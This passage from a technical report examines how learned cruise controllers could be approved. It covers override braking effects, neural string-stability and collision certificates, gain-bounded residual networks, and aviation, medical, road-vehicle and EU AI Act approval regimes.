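An override that prevents a collision brakes the car sharply, and the cars behind may amplify that braking. Suppose the learned car is travelling at 30 metres per second when a car travelling at 25 metres per second merges 25 metres ahead of it. Under Lichtlé and colleagues' rule, the learned car brakes at 3 metres per second squared for 1.9 seconds and slows to 24.3 metres per second. The gap never falls below 20 metres. This is much harder braking than necessary, since 1.25 metres per second squared would have kept the cars at least 15 metres apart.

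The next car back is the example ACC car from the section on string stability, with a time gap of 1.2 seconds. According to its equations, it brakes at no more than about 1.5 metres per second squared, half as hard as the learned car. How much it slows depends on what the learned car does after its own speed has dropped by 5.7 metres per second. If the merging car speeds up and the learned car returns to 30 metres per second at 1 metre per second squared, the follower slows by only 3.8 metres per second. If the learned car stays at the lower speed for 15 seconds, the follower slows by 6.4 metres per second, more than the learned car did.

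This follower therefore damps the sharp braking best but amplifies slow changes, so a long recovery harms traffic more than a brief, hard brake. Even after a quick recovery, the slow part of the disturbance can grow from car to car and become noticeable again further back.

The override is still justified, because a traffic wave is better than a crash, but a collision limit alone doesn't cover every harm that matters. An approval test would have to check how the override ends as well as when it begins, and count unneeded activations like those of HelmUK's emergency braking.

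An override that brakes more gently has to start earlier, at a longer gap, to remain safe. It would then activate more often, and the fixed rule would do more of the driving that the network was trained to do.

In a CACC string, the override creates an additional risk because followers respond to what their leader transmits by radio. A follower that copies 80 per cent of its leader's acceleration would begin braking at 2.4 metres per second squared as soon as it received the override's command. The leader must transmit that command rather than the network's original output, or the follower will receive false information just as the car ahead brakes hard.

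### Outside the training conditions

Other physical tests of learned controllers for connected vehicles have been much smaller than the one in Nashville. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes one on a scale model of a roundabout. A controller trained with random noise in its measurements and commands reduced travel time by 5 per cent compared with one trained without noise. Training with noise prepares a network for small errors, but not necessarily for situations the simulator leaves out.

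*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) studied how learned speed controllers perform outside their training conditions. It used new simulated environments to stand in for the real world and required each controller to keep a measure of safety cost below 20. A controller trained under a single set of conditions averaged 19 in training and 31 in the new environments. One trained under varied conditions averaged 15 in training and 22 in the new environments.

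Han and Feng's method estimates the new conditions from recent driving and drives cautiously until the estimate improves. Its cost rose only from 14 to 17, although it scored lower on driving performance than the controller trained under varied conditions. The safety guarantee assumes that the real environment lies within the range covered in training, which an assessor would have to establish separately.

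The controller that failed worst on safety still smoothed traffic well, and it would have passed a test that measured only how well it damped disturbances. Its speed varied 45 per cent as much as its leader's in training and 50 per cent as much in the new environments.

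## Proving string stability for a neural network

Road tests and simulations show how a network behaves only in the situations tested. For the ACC law with two gains, a page of algebra covered every small disturbance. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) sought a similar guarantee for neural networks and knew of no earlier work that had rigorously provided one. Their method replaces the transfer function with a second trained network, and a separate program searches for states in which that network violates the required conditions.

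### What a linear approximation misses

A transfer function exists only for linear equations, in which doubling a disturbance doubles the response. Each unit in a typical network multiplies its inputs by trained numbers, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. As the gap and speed change, units switch on and off, which changes the car's effective gains.

An engineer can still approximate the network near one steady speed by measuring how much its output changes when each input changes slightly. Call these slopes a for the gap, b for the car's own speed (with the sign reversed, since a faster car should accelerate less) and c for the speed difference. Monteil, Bouroche and Leith (2016), in *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic*, derive a condition for string stability that amounts to

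b² + 2bc ≥ 2a

For the ACC law, a = k₁, b = k₁T and c = k₂, which gives the energy test from the section on string stability. *On the string stability of neural network-based car-following models* replaces each of two published networks with a smooth approximation, then applies the same approach. The results agreed completely with simulations.

A network that fails this test amplifies some small disturbances at that speed. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because the test does not cover larger disturbances. Monteil and colleagues demonstrated this with the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula, using settings that narrowly passed. When they made the first vehicle brake at 5 or 7 metres per second squared for five seconds, the disturbance grew along the line. At 7, it grew until vehicles stopped. According to them, the braking pushed the vehicles into a range of lower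 speeds, where the same settings would fail the test.

Zhou and colleagues found a sharper change in a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They made vehicles in a simulated platoon speed up and slow down every 15 seconds. When the speed varied by 4 metres per second, the largest gain from one vehicle to the next was 1.001, just above the string stability limit of 1. At 7 metres per second it was 4.6. A linear approximation gives the same gain for both speed variations.

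### A function for each vehicle

Zhou and colleagues' method produces a neural certificate, a trained function whose checked properties imply that a controller is stable within a stated range. The method is based on the Lyapunov function, a standard tool for proving local stability. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state of a system a number, which is zero in the steady state and positive in every other state. If V falls at every time step, the system must return to its steady state, so stability can be proved without solving the system's equations.

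In a platoon, each vehicle gets its own V, calculated from how far its spacing and speed are from their steady values. If each car responds only to the one ahead, the main condition is

V(own, next step) ≤ γ₁ · V(own, now) + γ₂ · V(car ahead, now) + ψ · |d|

Here d is an outside disturbance acting on the car and ψ is a constant. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ must add up to less than 1, and so must the larger set of weights for a car that responds to more neighbours. V must lie between two increasing functions of the size of the deviation, so a small V always means a small deviation.

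The proof that this works is short. Let M be the largest V anywhere in the string and D the largest disturbance term, ψ · |d|. Every V on the right-hand side is at most M, so

M(next step) ≤ (γ₁ + γ₂) · M(now) + D

With weights of 0.6 and 0.35, M is at most 95 per cent of its previous value plus D. The effect of the starting errors fades, and the disturbance terms add up to at most D · (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …), which is 20D. This bound does not depend on the number of vehicles.

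With weights of 0.6 and 0.45, the total is 1.05 and the same sum grows forever, so it gives no bound that holds for strings of any length. An engineer could still calculate a limit for each car in a particular string, but the limits grow towards the back. If every car experiences the same D, the limit is 2.5D for the first follower, 45D for the tenth and about 7,200D for the fiftieth. The real cars might do much better, but this certificate would not prove it.

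The result is string stability in its weaker sense, so a car's speed can still deviate more than that of the car ahead. For example, if V can be anywhere from one to four times the deviation, a car could have a slightly smaller V than the car ahead but a deviation more than three times as large.

### Searching for counterexamples

Finding a suitable V by hand is difficult, so Zhou and colleagues train a network for V, a second network for the controller, and the weights together. The new controller starts from an existing one, such as a reinforcement-learning policy. Training penalises any violation of the conditions and any departure from the original controller's commands. After each update, the program rescales the weights so that their total stays below 1.

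Low penalties on the training data do not prove that the condition holds between the data points. A neural network verifier, such as α,β-CROWN or Marabou, can check the condition there. It takes a box of states, for example all gaps from 20 to 21 metres and all speeds from 25 to 26 metres per second, and calculates limits on the network's output anywhere in the box. If the worst limit satisfies the condition, every state in the box does too. If it doesn't, the verifier can split the box and calculate tighter limits for the parts.

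Suppose a tiny network outputs max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and the verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 for x between 0 and 2. Over the whole interval, the first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the upper bound is 2, which is too high. Splitting the interval at 1 gives an upper bound of 1 for the left half. Splitting the right half at 1.5 gives an upper bound of 1.5 for each piece, which completes the proof. Real verifiers calculate tighter bounds, but the number of pieces can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

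When the verifier finds a state that breaks the condition, Zhou and colleagues add 20 slightly altered copies of it to the training data, so that training covers the region around the state as well as the state itself. They retrain the networks and rerun the verifier until it finds no more counterexamples.

### The platoon experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in simulated platoons that mixed automated cars with human drivers. The networks for V and the controller each had three layers, with 64 units per hidden layer, similar in size to the controller that Lichtlé and colleagues trained for Interstate 24. Training started with 30,000 pairs of states, and training and verification took only two rounds for the platoon.

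| Platoon | Method | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 vehicles | Every vehicle from scratch | 1,633 s | 138 s |
| 10 vehicles | Certificates reused | 1,066 s | 41 s |
| 50 vehicles | Every vehicle from scratch | Not finished in 4 hours | Not finished in 4 hours |
| 50 vehicles | Certificates reused | 1,072 s | 47 s |

The faster method can use one check for two cars if they have the same equations, controller and kind of neighbour. When a car joins the back of a chain, the method needs to check only that car and the one ahead, since no car in front responds to the new one.

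As stated, the theorem on reuse does not cover a new platoon longer than the verified one, because it matches each car in the new platoon with a different car in the verified one. It extends easily to longer platoons if all the followers share one controller and one V, because the condition for the fortieth car is then identical to the condition for the fourth.

Real cars are not identical, and Zhou and colleagues offer a partial solution. If the equations depend linearly on a few parameters and V is convex (bowl-shaped), verifying the extreme combinations of those parameters is enough. With two parameters that each vary within a range, four checks would cover every car within those ranges.

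The retrained controller kept the largest gain at 0.993 for both sizes of the 15-second oscillation. With an earlier certificate method, the gain reached 1.12 for the larger one. But a 15-second oscillation is fairly easy to damp. The example ACC car with a 1.2-second gap reduces it to 84 per cent of its size, yet amplifies oscillations with periods longer than about 19 seconds. The case for the new controller at slower oscillations therefore depends on the certificate, which proves only the weaker property.

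Zhou and colleagues describe the loss of control performance as minimal but give no figure for how much worse the verified controller tracks its target.

### The margin for model error

The verifier checks a model of the car, which Zhou and colleagues also represent with a neural network trained on data. A small error in the model could turn a true inequality into a false one, so they require the condition to hold with a margin to spare. The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. This report calls them smoothness constants and writes them as S:

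margin = S(V) · [e + ½ · (S(car) + S(model)) · (1 + S(controller)) · g]

The number e is the largest error the engineers measured on a grid of test states, and g is the diagonal of one grid cell. Every state is within half a diagonal of its nearest grid point, so the second term bounds how much the error can grow between grid points.

Keeping this margin small can require a very large number of measurements. If the model has five inputs, each with a range of 20 units, a grid with points one unit apart requires about 4 million measurements. If all four constants are 1 and the model is perfect at every grid point, the margin is still 4.5, which is large compared with deviations of at most 10 units. Reducing it to 0.045 would require a grid a hundred times finer in every direction, with about 3 × 10¹⁶ points.

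A designer could get a smaller margin than the one in this example. The formula adds the constants for the car and the model even where the two nearly agree. Some of the physics, such as how the gap changes with the speed difference, is also known exactly and does not need to be learned. But whether the guarantee applies to a real car may depend on the size of the margin, which Zhou and colleagues do not report for their experiments.

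### What the proof takes for granted

The formula needs a smoothness constant for the real car. Software can calculate a safe upper limit on a network's constant, but Zhou and colleagues assume the car's constant is known from physics. Test data cannot confirm the car's constant, because a sharper response could always lie between two measurements. A gear change or a switch from motor braking to friction brakes can change acceleration abruptly, so a manufacturer would have to justify the constant for each such event.

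The proof also assumes that gaps, speeds and disturbances stay within a bounded range. Zhou and colleagues verify the condition inside the range but do not check that the cars remain there. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes how to add this check for a single system without disturbances. The method looks for a level low enough that every state with V below it lies inside the verified range, even allowing for jumps within one time step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, combines such a level with the box-shaped ranges that the verifier can handle.

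The same idea could work for a string. Suppose every state with V of 4 or less lies inside the range, and the weights total 0.95. If D is 0.1 and every V starts at 4 or less, every V is at most 3.9 at the next step, so the string stays inside the range. If D is 0.3, V could reach 4.1 and the proof no longer applies. An approval would therefore have to state the size of the disturbance as part of the certificate.

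The condition fails at the steady state when there is no disturbance. Every V is zero there, so the next V would have to be less than zero by the margin, but V can never be negative. Other researchers face similar difficulties. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) excludes a small region around the steady state from the proof. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that rounding errors there can lead to wrong conclusions and analyses that region separately, as does *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026).

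A small excluded region may be acceptable for a car, but a certificate that excluded speed deviations of up to 1 metre per second would allow the persistent oscillation that Donà and colleagues found in a production car.

A lasting change of speed is a more serious problem. Suppose a string of identical cars shares one V, and the leader slows from 30 to 25 metres per second and stays there. Every follower eventually settles at 25 with the same new gap, so they all have the same value of V, say 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.35, the condition requires each car's value to fall to 0.95 at the next step, but it stays at 1 because the cars have settled. A verifier should report this state as a counterexample unless it lies outside the range or the disturbance term makes up the difference for every car. Zhou and colleagues build their certificates around a single steady state, so an assessor would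 have to ask how they handle changes in cruising speed.

The platoon model also leaves out brake lag, radio delay and lost messages, so commands take effect immediately and each controller always knows its neighbours' states. Brake lag alone can turn a pass into a failure. Designers could represent a delay by adding past states to the model's inputs. At ten steps per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds would add three earlier copies of the leader's data, making both the verification and the grid of measurements larger.

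The proof assumes that the human drivers in the platoon follow a standard formula, so the certificate covers real drivers only if their behavior matches that formula within the margin.

### Proving collision safety as well

String stability does not prevent collisions, so *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) adds a second certificate, a barrier function h trained alongside V. The function h is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as a gap that is too short for the speed. The main condition limits how fast h may fall. When h reaches zero and the neighbouring cars are safe, it may not fall any further, so a platoon that starts in a safe state remains in one.

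Training again starts from a reinforcement-learning controller, this time for three cars following a leader, and the verifier is Marabou. Training and verification took 37 minutes for three followers and two hours for six, but did not finish for 30 followers. The researchers reused the three-car result to cover 300 cars with no extra computation.

This study does measure the loss in performance. The average error in tracking the desired speed rose 12 per cent, from 0.384 to 0.429. The average time to collision rose slightly, from 27.4 to 27.9 seconds, but this is weak evidence of safety because one dangerous second barely affects the average. The case for safety rests mainly on the barrier function.

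The new V condition has no disturbance term and does not prove string stability. It would, for example, allow

rate of change of V(own) ≤ −1 · V(own) + 2 · V(car ahead)

If the V of the car ahead stayed at 1, the follower's V could settle at 2 and the next car's at 4. This condition guarantees only that every V would die away once the leader drove steadily. The 2025 condition rules out this growth from car to car by keeping the sum of the weights below 1.

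The margin in the 2026 paper also covers the error from approximating continuous motion with the verifier's time steps. But the paper treats the largest model error at the grid points as the maximum everywhere, without the 2025 allowance for states between those points. Zhou, Wu and Yang leave delays, disturbances and tests on real hardware to future work.

### A learned correction with a limit

In *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026) avoid most of the verification by limiting the network's role. A conventional linear controller does most of the control. An observer estimates the difference between the real vehicle and the model and compensates for it, and the network adds a correction for the remaining error.

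The guarantee depends on the network's gain, which is how strongly it can respond to its inputs, measured by energy. After training, the program moves the network's parameters to the nearest values that satisfy a matrix inequality. This puts a fixed bound on the gain, whatever data the network learned from. Unlike runtime overrides, which restrict a network's influence only when the car nears a limit, the bound applies all the time.

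The stability proof requires the product of two gains to be less than 1. Suppose the linear controller and vehicle amplify the energy measure of a disturbance by at most a factor of 4, and the network's gain is at most 0.2. A correction of size 1 can then cause a deviation of size 4, which produces a further correction of size 0.8. Each round is smaller than the last, so the total stays finite. With a network gain of 0.3, the product would be 1.2 and the proof would fail. String stability needs a stricter limit, because each car's correction also affects the cars behind.

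The proof bounds the harm the network can do, but only experiments can show that it helps. In the example, adding the network raises the guaranteed limit on the car's deviation from 4 to 24 times the remaining error.

Delgado and colleagues tested the controller on three 4-kilogram vehicles, a leader and two followers, with a one-second time gap and messages sent over Wi-Fi. The network, which had only one memory value and two nonlinear units, reduced the typical spacing error by 40.9 per cent for the first follower, from 21.7 to 12.8 centimetres, and by 12.2 per cent for the second, from 13.6 to 11.9 centimetres. Speed errors fell by about 30 per cent for both.

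The network reduced both followers' spacing errors, but it reduced the first's by a larger proportion. The second follower's error was 63 per cent of the first's without the network and 93 per cent with it, so errors shrank less from one car to the next. This matters for a longer string, but two followers are too few to show whether a third or fourth would have had a larger error than the car ahead.

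The proof also omits limits on braking and acceleration, so it does not cover an emergency stop. The equations leave out the Wi-Fi delays and losses that affected the experiment. Delgado and colleagues publish the linear controller's gains but not the limit on the network or the other values needed to check the conditions, so their results do not show whether the guarantee applied to the tested controller.

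### What an assessor could accept

An assessor can check a certificate without trusting the way it was found. *LLM2Cert* (2026) goes further by using language models to propose certificates, which mathematical solvers and the proof-checking language Lean then verify. For a platoon, the manufacturer would hand over the controller, the functions V, the weights, the vehicle model and the exact range. The assessor could then run an independent verifier. In the 50-vehicle experiment, verification took less than a minute.

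An assessor could use the 2025 method to accept that a particular network keeps disturbances in a particular model within a fixed limit, for the stated range and any string length that the reuse argument covers. This is stronger evidence than any number of simulations of the same model. To apply the result to a car, the manufacturer would also have to supply the numerical margin, track measurements to support it, a proof that the cars stay within the stated range, and a model with realistic brake lag and radio delay. If the rule required every car to damp its leader's disturbance, the manufacturer would need a different certificate, because this one doesn't prove that.

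The January 2026 certificates could support a claim that the modelled cars never enter a defined set of unsafe states. The assessor would have to check that the definition is strict enough, for instance that it counts a gap too short for an emergency stop as unsafe. String stability would need a separate proof, and the margin would have to include the missing allowance for variation between grid points.

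Delgado and colleagues' design fits existing approval practice best. An assessor could examine the linear controller with classical methods and then check one inequality for the network. If the manufacturer retrained the network within the same limit, the stability argument would still hold, and only the performance tests would need repeating. Before accepting the design for a road car, the assessor would need the missing values, an analysis of braking limits and message loss, and tests with full-size vehicles in a longer string.

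## How aviation, medicine and road regulation approve learned components

A manufacturer with a verified network still needs an approval process that can use the proof. European aviation authorities have drafted detailed evidence requirements for learned components, but these are not yet law. The US medical regulator already approves some retraining in advance. Road regulation relies mainly on a safety case that the manufacturer writes.

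### Aviation: data and training as evidence

Engineers can trace each piece of ordinary aircraft software back to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, explains that they can't do this directly for a neural network, because training produces its detailed design.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to provide evidence about the data and the training process. Applicants first specify what the system is for and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it may operate. For a cruise controller, these conditions would include speeds, gaps between vehicles, slopes and radio delays. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking how the applicant selected the data, whether the data are representative, and whether the evidence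 covers abnormal conditions.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. One method it suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and check the amount of data and the model's stability in each. The number of boxes grows quickly, like the grid of test states in Zhou and colleagues' proof. Six measurements with 20 intervals each give 64 million boxes. Some combinations never occur in traffic, but the applicant would have to justify leaving them out.

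EASA expects operators to detect declining performance and unexpected behaviour at run time, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Under ASTM International's F3269, a voluntary practice for runtime assurance, the applicant has to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the usual standard, but not the complex function itself.

The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard allows only offline training, so a model can't keep learning in flight. A retrained model is a change to the aircraft's design. Under EU aviation law, a change that appreciably affects airworthiness generally needs EASA's approval.

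### What aviation has not settled

EASA's current guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in 2024. EASA says the paper is not definitive guidance, but the agency can apply its objectives to individual certification projects. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first rules on AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

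The first proposal leaves out reinforcement learning. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. The consultation closed on 12 August.

ARP6983/ED-324 is narrower. Its first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The draft also applies only up to software level C, which excludes components that need level A or B. Aviation grades software from E to A by the harm a failure could cause, with A for failures that could be catastrophic. The draft would exclude the cruise controller that Lichtlé and colleagues trained for Interstate 24 at any level, because they used reinforcement learning.

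The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 as the target. The group plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects EASA to recognise the standard as a way of complying with its future rules.

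The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is studying learned components at the highest design assurance level, DAL A. Its *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) is a research report, not an approval. The report uses "overarching properties", an approach that requires showing that the specification is right, that the product meets it, and that nothing else in the product could cause unacceptable harm.

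### ACAS Xu: checking a network against a table

ACAS Xu advises an uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advisory for a huge number of situations and stored the results in lookup tables. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that the tables take up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate an early version of the tables, and together the networks take up about 3 megabytes.

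These networks became a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes ten properties for networks with 300 units each. One property is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

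A network could satisfy all ten properties and still lead an aircraft into a collision, because each property concerns a single advisory and a collision follows from a series of them. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that verification must include the aircraft's motion. Bak and Tran included it when they analysed the early networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They found the system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advisories instantly and an intruder that flies straight.

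Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare a network with the original table at every point on a grid of situations and store each point where the network is wrong, together with the correct advisory. In flight, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is among the stored errors, the software uses the stored advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

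They tested this on two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The turning system's 40 networks were right at 99.65 per cent of 2.15 million grid points, leaving about 7,500 errors to store. The climbing system's nine networks were right at 97.77 per cent of 36.5 million points, leaving about 810,000 errors.

The network and its list of errors together match the table at every grid point, which is an unusually strict specification to meet. EASA asks applicants to bound how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than in training, but its guidance acknowledges that the available statistical bounds are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues check every grid point instead of relying on such a bound. Even a poor network would pass this check, but it would need a longer list of errors.

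However, the check covers only the grid points. The turning grid has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which shifts the apparent position of an intruder 10,000 feet away by almost 800 feet (240 metres) sideways. The original tables blend the values of neighbouring points instead of rounding. An earlier study, by Damour and colleagues in 2021, checked whole boxes of situations instead of single points, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft already at their closest.

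It is also doubtful whether these two systems need a network. The combined files take up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes, while a plain list storing only the chosen advisory, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 and 35 mebibytes and give exactly the same answers. A network might save space for the full ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues estimate would have about 1.2 billion situations per network, but they did not test this. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compress the ACAS Xu tables without using a network or introducing errors. An assessor could reasonably ask why a developer needs a learned component when an exact method is available.

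A cruise controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such table. Engineers train it with a reward because they don't know the best acceleration for every situation, so an assessor has no list of correct answers to compare the network with. Such a comparison would work for a network that only imitates an approved formula.

### Medicine: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. The current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates a December 2024 version.

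The application must still state what the device is for and provide evidence that it works. The plan adds three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

Suppose a network detects signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it detects at least 92 per cent of strokes in a separate test set. The manufacturer would need a new application to extend the network's use to children if the FDA had authorised it only for adults.

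The pass mark alone is not enough, because a version that really detects 90 per cent of strokes has about a one in five chance of scoring at least 92 per cent on a test with 200 stroke cases. If the manufacturer tried five such versions, each on a fresh test set, there would be an almost 70 per cent chance that at least one would pass. A good plan therefore also limits the number of attempts or requires a larger test. It should compare each new version with the one the FDA originally authorised, because small permitted declines could add up over several updates.

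A plan controls which versions reach patients, but it does not limit what an authorised version can output at runtime. If the device needs such a limit, for example a maximum dose, the manufacturer has to build it in separately.

The FDA's recommendations are voluntary. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". However, US law gives the FDA the power to authorise plans, and a manufacturer that goes beyond its plan may need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a new application is needed.

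A road authority could use the same idea for Delgado and colleagues' platoon controller by approving in advance any retraining that keeps the network's gain within the limit. UN Regulation 156 instead requires the manufacturer to assess whether each software update affects an existing approval.

### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A string-unstable car can create such a hazard even though all its parts work as designed, and so can a lorry that blocks a radio signal. A broken radio would fall under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers identify situations that could trigger a hazard, set criteria for acceptable risk and look for dangerous situations they haven't yet thought of. The standard leaves any limit on amplification to the manufacturer, as UN Regulation 171 does.

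ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this thinking to learned components. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI component and its data, argues from evidence that the component meets them, and monitors it after release. Retraining requires repeating the steps it affects. The document is a publicly available specification, an early kind of standard that ISO must eventually convert into a full one or withdraw. It is the only industry-specific standard among the three international AI standards in an overview by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator.

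UL 4600, an American standard, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case has to address but sets no pass marks for tests. It also requires measurements that show whether the safety case still holds once vehicles are on the road. A manufacturer that had assumed one radio interruption an hour would have to revise its safety case if its trucks recorded one every 27 minutes, as in the German platooning trial. CACC is outside the standard's scope as long as a driver supervises it.

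### The UN regulation on automated driving

The automated-driving rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 also depend on a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers need a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling risks. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that this system must cover the product's whole life. Accepted evidence includes simulation, track tests and driving in real traffic, and manufacturers must keep monitoring vehicles after sale. A manufacturer that retrains a network would therefore need to review the safety case again.

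The manufacturer has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. If an automated truck used radio messages to follow 0.6 seconds behind another, the manufacturer would have to explain in its safety case what happens when the messages stop. The final negotiations also changed the fallback requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. String stability is harder to assess under this test, because "unreasonable risk" doesn't translate into a limit on amplification.

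The forum adopted two documents. One is a global technical regulation, which countries without type approval can write into their own law. The other is a UN Regulation for type approval, numbered 185 in draft, which covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations received the text on 28 July 2026 and will treat it as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notification, a period that can't end before 28 January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

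Separate work under the UN forum could affect driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (2026) describes recommended requirements for AI in regulated vehicle safety systems, including dataset requirements, test thresholds and evaluation throughout a vehicle's life. In May 2026 these were only a proposal. Even if the forum accepts them, they might not apply to a learned ACC, because regulators have treated ACC as a comfort feature.

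### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies many AI safety components as high-risk, and a learned controller that could cause a crash would probably qualify. The Act's high-risk requirements, which cover matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness, apply directly to some products. For vehicles and aircraft, EU lawmakers must instead take these requirements into account when they write detailed rules under existing vehicle and aviation law, so a carmaker has no direct duty to meet them for a cruise controller. EASA's 2025 proposal shows how the requirements can reach a sector this way.

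The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect. Neither date introduces a string-stability test for cars, which would require a change to the vehicle rules.

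| Document | Status in December 2026 | Limits on its scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, usable in individual projects | Machine learning that assists or works with people |
| EASA's 2025 rule proposal | Draft | No reinforcement learning |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft of a voluntary standard | Supervised learning, up to level C |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary | Runtime assurance for aircraft |
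| FDA guidance on change control plans | Non-binding guidance | Medical devices sold in the United States |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Acceptance limits left to the manufacturer |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Vehicles without human supervision |
| UN Regulation 185 | Draft, objection period still running | Automated driving, not supervised CACC |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed | Reaches vehicles only through vehicle law |

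## Which lessons carry over to other safety-critical AI

The case of cruise control supports five claims about approving learned systems in general:

- An authority can require and test a behaviour without examining the controller that produces it.
- Parts that pass alone can fail once someone connects them, so tests have to cover the connected system.
- A fallback needs approval for the state in which it takes over.
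- A proof is worth only as much as its model and operating range.
- Making a human responsible can take the place of certification without doing its job.

These claims carry over more directly to microgrids than to teams of language-model agents. Microgrids are small power networks that obey nearly the same equations as a string of cars. Language-model agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by using software tools, and a team of them is only analogous to a string of cars.

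### The same equations in a power network

A microgrid gets much of its power from inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current. The inverters must all settle at the same frequency. Under a common scheme called droop control, an inverter lowers its frequency slightly when it supplies more power than its set point. Its voltage wave then falls behind those of its neighbours, and power flows in from them. This lets the inverters share the load without exchanging messages.

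Zhou and colleagues applied their certificate method to microgrids as well as platoons. They model each inverter as

rate of change of frequency = (−frequency error − η · excess power + ξ) / τ

Here η is the droop gain, τ is the inverter's response time and ξ is a correction that a neural network adjusts. The power flowing along a line depends on the phase difference between the inverters at its ends. That phase difference changes at a rate equal to the difference in their frequencies, just as the spacing between two cars changes at a rate equal to the difference in their speeds. Phase therefore corresponds to position and frequency to speed, and a disturbance at one inverter can grow as it travels along a chain of inverters.

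Training took six rounds of counterexamples for the microgrid, compared with two for the platoon. When Zhou and colleagues disturbed one inverter in simulation, the others recovered smoothly, but the researchers reported how much a disturbance grew from one unit to the next only for cars.

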